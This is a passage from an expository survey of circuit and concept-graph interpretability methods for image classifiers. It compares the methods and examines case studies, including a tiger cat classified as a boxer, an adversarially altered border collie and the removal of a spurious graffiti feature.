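Żukowska and colleagues searched for each class's circuit 20 times, each time with a different sample of 128 images. They compared the circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that occur in either. The similarity was between 0.6 and 0.8, so two circuits of equal size would share between 75% and 89% of their edges. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable in both models.

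Żukowska and colleagues interpret the differences as real redundancy, in which several overlapping circuits can do the same job. The example of the finch's head and wing shows how this could happen. But the circuits also became more alike as the sample grew from 8 to 128 images, so some of the differences must come from using too few images. It is safest to report how often each edge appears across repeated runs and to base claims only on edges that appear in nearly all of them. In this study, 34.5% of the edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs.

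Circuits made of neurons have the same problem. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses it with randomised smoothing, which runs an algorithm many times on randomly altered data and takes a vote over the results. According to Żukowska and colleagues, the method guarantees that the decision to include a neuron stays the same under limited changes to the dataset.

In a simple version of such a guarantee, each run uses a random sample that includes each image with a probability of 10%, and a neuron belongs to the circuit if more than half of the runs select it. Suppose 90% of the runs select a neuron. Replacing four images in the dataset can affect only the runs whose sample includes at least one of them, or about 34% of runs ($1 - 0.9^4$). At least 56% of the runs would still select the neuron, so it stays in the circuit. With five replaced images, the share could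 fall to 49%, and the guarantee no longer holds.

A guarantee like this means that the search is stable, not that its result is correct. If the inpainted images hide the role of the background, every run will miss it, and so will the vote across runs.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods with ICAT. The scope is the set of images that one graph describes.

| Method | Nodes | Edges | Scope | Main weakness |
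|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAT | Concept vectors | Contribution to alignment with a later concept | One image | Edges don't involve the class |
| CRP | Channels | Class relevance that passes through a chosen channel | One image | Channels often have several meanings |
| VCC | Clusters of image regions | Share of regions that move closer to a later concept | One class | Weights ignore the strength of the effect |
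| Granular Concept Circuits | Channels | Fall in a later channel after setting an earlier one to zero | One or several images | The overlap filter can remove real combinations |
| Residual replacement model | SAE features and error terms | Estimated effect on the class through a later feature | One image | Positions and attention are missing |
| Vi-CD | Attention heads and MLPs | Change in the logit after patching the edge | One class | Nodes are hard to name |

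Attribution edges are fast enough to compute for graphs with thousands of concepts, but they are approximations. Patching measures an actual change in the network but takes much longer. Vi-CD has to test every edge at least once, so finding a single circuit in ViT-Base takes at least 2,041 × 128, or about 261,000, patched runs, each on one image. This is feasible only because the graph has few nodes, whereas a concept graph has millions of possible edges.

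The measured effect of an intervention also depends on what replaces the original content. Setting a channel to zero removes everything it carries, including what it carries for almost every image. Replacing its value with the median removes only what is unusual about this image, and replacing it with the value from an inpainted image removes only what depends on the object. If a channel has a value of 10 for the finch photograph, 9 for the inpainted version and a median of 8, setting it to zero changes it by 10, using the median changes it by 2 and using the inpainted value changes it by 1. The three interventions can therefore rank the same edges differently without any of them being wrong.

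Attention heads and MLPs are parts of the model, so a graph of them has no reconstruction error. But a node such as "head 7 in layer 9" has no obvious meaning, and one head may do several unrelated things. Concept vectors and SAE features are easier to name but depend on the dictionary. Vi-CD is therefore better for finding parts of a ViT to change, while a feature graph is better for explaining a prediction.

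One can also combine the two approaches, using attribution to choose a few concepts and patching to check the edges between them. Five concepts in each of two layers give only 25 edges. One first sets each source concept's coefficient, one at a time, to its value from the inpainted image and records the new coefficients of the five target concepts, which takes 5 runs. One then inserts each of these new coefficients separately into an otherwise unchanged run and records the class logit, which takes another 25 runs. These 30 runs per image measure how much of each source concept's effect on the class passes through each target concept.

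## What the graphs show about right and wrong predictions

### Fewer concepts towards the output

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* describes how a class graph changes from layer to layer. The table gives averages for ResNet50 over 50 ImageNet classes. The branching factor measures how many links a concept has to the neighbouring layer.

| Stage | Concepts | Branching factor | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
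| 1 | 10.4 | 5.5 | .414 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 4.9 | .554 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 2.8 | .476 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.9 | .917 |

The paper summarises the pattern as many weak concepts in early layers and fewer, stronger ones in late layers. It also reports graphs of all layers for ten classes in VGG16, MobileNetv3 and MViT, a transformer. Their branching factors ranged from 5 to 15 before falling to about two near the output. The number of concepts peaked at around 20, about a third of the way through the network, and also fell to about two. These last two concepts are usually the object and its background, so the background often counts as evidence. For example, a concept that covers road, trees and people is strongly linked to the class "tow truck".

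Part of the decline comes from the procedure. VCC forms 25 clusters per layer and drops any with fewer regions than a minimum, which its formula sets at seven or more. In ResNet50's last stage, the average region covers 47.9% of the image, so 50 images yield about 104 regions, or four per cluster. Most clusters are then too small to keep, whatever the network represents. In the first stage, the average region covers 4.2% of the image, which gives about 48 regions per cluster. The branching factor is not independent evidence, because a concept can't have more links to a layer than that layer has concepts.

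The claim about strength is even weaker. In ResNet50, only the last edge weight stands out, and VCC uses a different score for edges to the class than for edges between layers. In the graphs that cover all layers, VGG16's average weight falls in the later layers, MobileNetv3's drops sharply before the last one, and MViT's stays about level.

Comparisons between networks are more informative, since the procedure is the same for each. ResNet50 and VGG16 had fewer low-level concepts after training on images with altered textures, and also after training with random colour changes. Both networks apparently rely less on properties that their training made unreliable.

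### From colours to objects in vision transformers

The features in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* progress from colours to objects, and its graph for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple follows the same order. The features it shows for layers 0 to 5 respond mainly to green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and features for round fruits in layer 8. A feature active only for Granny Smiths appears in layer 9 and persists to the final layer.

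The method can trace a single feature as well as a class. A detector for upper-half curves in layer 3 depends on simpler curve and line detectors, which depend on colour contrasts in layer 0. The hand-traced circuits in InceptionV1 have the same sequence, so two very different architectures seem to build curve detectors in a similar way.

Many of the strong edges connect features whose vectors point in nearly the same direction, so these edges probably show where the shortcuts copied a feature forward. A chain of green features across six layers may therefore be a single result that the network computed early and then kept.

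### Many parts together or any of several

Two networks can use the same concepts but combine them differently. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2024), Jiang, Khorram and Li divided 5,000 ImageNet images into 7×7 patches and blurred all but a few, searching for the smallest sets that kept at least 90% of the original class probability. They then removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the subsets that kept at least half of the original probability.

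If there are many such subsets, the network adds up evidence from many parts, so the score falls only gradually as parts are removed. Jiang and colleagues call this compositional. A disjunctive network can use any of several small combinations of patches, but each combination fails quickly when a patch is missing.

| Network | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Subsets that keep half |
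|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, taught by a CNN | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| ConvNeXt-T, small filters | 9.3 | 6.6 | 3,090 |
| The same with batch normalisation | 9.3 | 6.5 | 673 |
| Swin-T, small windows | 8.1 | 7.5 | 4,276 |
| The same with batch normalisation | 9.4 | 7.2 | 943 |

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with several design features of transformers, including layer normalisation. It has no attention, yet it is as compositional as the transformers. When Jiang and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T with batch normalisation, the number of subsets fell by 78% in both. Smaller filters or attention windows had reduced it by only about 40%. The type of normalisation therefore mattered more than whether the network used convolution or attention.

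Their explanation is that batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, which lets a few strong channels dominate the prediction, whereas layer normalisation works across channels. The activations they measured in ConvNeXt-T fit this account. But normalisation isn't the only factor, because DeiT-S became much more disjunctive when it had a CNN as its teacher, even though it still used layer normalisation.

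The averages call for some caution. The original ConvNeXt-T has about ten sufficient sets of six patches per image. Each set has only 62 smaller subsets, so ten sets would give about 620, but the reported average is 5,360. Either a few images with very large sets dominate the average, or the count includes the same subset several times. Jiang and colleagues also stress that the differences are trends across a dataset and that any of the networks may use either strategy on a single image.

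ResNet50 uses batch normalisation and is fairly disjunctive, so it may keep its prediction for a complete photograph even after a concept it used is removed. When testing a concept graph, it therefore helps to repeat the removal with other parts of the object covered.

### The house finch and the colour red

Kim and colleagues conclude from their ResNet50 graph that red is crucial for classifying a bird as a house finch. This is plausible, because the junco, the other bird in the graph, is mostly grey.

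However, a high attribution in the graph is only a prediction about what would happen if the concept were removed. Red could also be evidence for birds in general, or the network could recognise this finch without it.

To test whether "red" helps the network tell a house finch from a junco, one can replace the coefficients of "red" with their average over many images and run the rest of the network. Suppose the logits are 12 for "house finch" and 7 for "junco". If they fall to 8 and 6.5, the finch's lead shrinks from 5 to 1.5, so red helps tell the two apart. If both fall by 4, the lead is unchanged and red is only general evidence. Removing another concept of similar size shows how much of the fall comes from the disturbance itself. One can also run the reverse test by adding "red" at the position of a junco's chest and checking whether the logit for "house finch" rises.

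### A tiger cat classified as a boxer

Kim and colleagues also used their graphs to examine two errors. In one, the network classified a photograph of a tiger cat as a boxer, a breed of dog. One of the graph's two main routes leads from concepts in the lower half of the image, such as "striped feline face" and "striped feline legs", to "tiger cat" and "tiger". The other leads from concepts in the upper half to "boxer".

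The two routes explain why both classes received some support, but not why the boxer class scored higher. Each edge score measures alignment with that edge's own target concept, so edge thickness can't be compared between routes. Attributing the difference between the two logits would put the edges on a common scale.

Kim and colleagues attribute the error to the model's inability to resolve the competing influences. A simpler possibility, worth checking first, is that the upper half contains an actual dog. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so correctly identifying a second animal counts as an error.

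Removing the boxer concepts in the lowest block of the route would test the diagnosis. If "tiger cat" becomes the top class, the boxer route was preventing the correct prediction. If the prediction changes to "tiger" or another class instead, the boxer route mattered, but the evidence for "tiger cat" was too weak even without it. Filling in the upper half of the photograph would be a second test that doesn't depend on the concept dictionary.

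### A border collie that becomes a sea slug

The other error is deliberate. Kim and colleagues altered a photograph of a border collie with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every colour value by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction favours the target class $t$:

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, t)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss for the target class. This attack is meant to change the prediction, unlike the attacks on saliency maps, which leave it unchanged. After the attack, the network scored "sea slug" at .310 and "border collie" at .00084. The paper calls these values logits, but they look like probabilities.

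The graph for the altered image contains a strong "black-white stripe" concept, which normally belongs to the dog's fur, and a weak "sea-slug wrinkle" concept. Both feed a "sea-slug" concept near the output. The wrinkle concept comes from "wrinkle-like shape", "white-black rounded ear" and "white fur". According to Kim and colleagues, the attack reuses the stripes and adds the wrinkles.

"Reuses" and "injects" describe a change, so using them requires comparing the attacked image's graph with the original photograph's. If the edge from stripes to sea slug is just as strong in the original's graph, the attack didn't create it. The concept names are also less reliable for attacked images, because people chose them by looking at ordinary photographs, and an attack can push an activation towards "wrinkle" without any wrinkles in the image.

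This case is unusually easy to test because the original and altered photographs line up pixel for pixel. One can copy the wrinkle coefficients from the original into the run on the altered image, position by position, and check whether the prediction returns to "border collie". Copying them the other way tests whether they produce "sea slug". One can also rebuild the altered image's activations from the concepts alone. If the prediction is then no longer "sea slug", the attack works mainly through the residual and the graph does not capture it.

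### A tricycle with a hood

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* traces a different kind of error, in which ResNet50 classified a tricycle as a rickshaw. The method divides the photograph into regions and compares each region's activations with the concepts in the graphs for the two classes. The wheel and handlebars were closer to tricycle concepts, but most regions were closer to rickshaw concepts. This was true of the background and the collapsible hood from the second stage to the last.

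The text says that these concepts may have caused the error, but the figure caption says that the model focused heavily on the hood. The comparison can't show this because it measures only resemblance, and a region can closely resemble a rickshaw concept yet contribute little to the prediction. The comparison doesn't use the class score for this photograph, and the edges in both graphs come from other images.

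Any misclassified image can also be expected to resemble the wrong class somewhat, since the last layer's activations determine the prediction. A useful control would be to run the same comparison on correctly classified tricycles with hoods. If their hoods are just as close to rickshaw concepts, the hood alone doesn't explain the error. The direct test is to fill in the hood and see whether the prediction changes to "tricycle", then to fill in an equal area of background in a separate run. One could also add the hood to other tricycles and count how many the network classifies as rickshaws.

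In the paper's second example, which has the same structure, ResNet50 classified a church as a vault. The regions around the door resembled vault concepts, while the door itself resembled a church concept. The paper also mentions missing evidence, such as sky and columns for the church and children for the tricycle, but this is a separate hypothesis that removing the door frame or the hood wouldn't test.

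### Removing graffiti from the evidence for freight cars

The residual replacement study did intervene. In ImageNet, photographs of freight cars often contain graffiti, so a classifier can learn a spurious correlation, treating graffiti as evidence for a freight car. For each of seven classes with known spurious correlations, the study built a graph from one image, showing three features per layer. In the freight car graph, the "freight car" feature in layer 10 depended on features for graffiti, containers and wheels in layer 9.

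The researchers then removed the spurious feature from the model and measured its ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. They also measured how well the class score separated images of the real object from images with only the spurious feature, such as graffiti without a freight car. They report this separation as an area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random image of the real object scores higher than a random image with only the spurious feature. As a reference, they used SpuFix, an existing method that analyses all the training images of a class.

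| Model | Accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | .849 | .854 |
| Spurious features removed | .848 | .904 |
| SpuFix | .848 | .917 |

The removal reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs by about a third, from 14.6% to 9.6%. This is much better evidence than a graph alone, because the graph led to a specific change and the model responded as predicted. The gain also extended to images not used to build the graphs, and it was close to the gain from SpuFix, which needs far more data.

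The accuracy figure offers little reassurance about the seven classes, because they make up only 350 of the 50,000 validation images. Misclassifying all 350 would lower accuracy by at most .007. A drop of .001 is about 50 images, and if all of them belonged to these classes, one in seven of their images would have changed from right to wrong. Accuracy for each of the seven classes would show whether this happened.

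The experiment also started from classes with known spurious features, so it tests whether people can find a suspected feature in the graph, which is easier than finding an unsuspected one. Removing the container or wheel feature for comparison would show whether the gain is specific to graffiti. The result also doesn't confirm the edge from graffiti to "freight car", because removing a feature blocks all its routes to the class at once. Żukowska and colleagues came closer to testing the links themselves by steering edges in weapon circuits, with random edges as a control.

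### Common errors in reading a graph

A concept's name is easy to mistake for part of the data. In the 2024 graphs of Kim and colleagues, the image that best matches "round head" shows a girl's head, and the best match for "rounded cone" shows a folded arm. The team chose these names after looking at each concept's ten nearest examples and its location in the image. Someone who saw only the best match might have chosen "face" and "elbow" and interpreted the same edges differently. Reading the graph once with numbers instead of names shows whether an argument depends on the names.

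Authors also choose which cases to publish. Kim and colleagues and VCC each diagnose two errors, but neither paper gives a success rate for its diagnoses. Even if two randomly chosen diagnoses had both proved correct, the true success rate could be as low as about 22%, because two successes would still happen 5% of the time at that rate. A better study would draw 100 errors at random, use the graph to name the concept responsible for each, and count how often removing that concept corrects the prediction.

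The figures leave out most of each graph. The finch graph shows a handful of the thousands of concepts in each layer, and the graphs for the tiger cat and the border collie show only the top three layers. Suppose five visible concepts contribute 0.5 each to the logit and 200 omitted ones contribute 0.05 each. The visible concepts then account for 2.5 out of 12.5, or a fifth of the total, even though each contributes ten times as much as any omitted one. A caption should therefore state what share of the total the visible concepts cover, with positive and negative contributions listed separately.

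Finally, a graph of one image doesn't describe its whole class. The residual replacement study notes that the network may use different pathways for images of the same class, and found that their features overlap more in the later layers than in the early ones. A finch photographed from behind may show no red on its chest, but the network could still recognise it by its beak or wings. To show that ResNet50 recognises house finches by their red plumage, one would have to remove "red" from many finch photographs and report how many predictions change.
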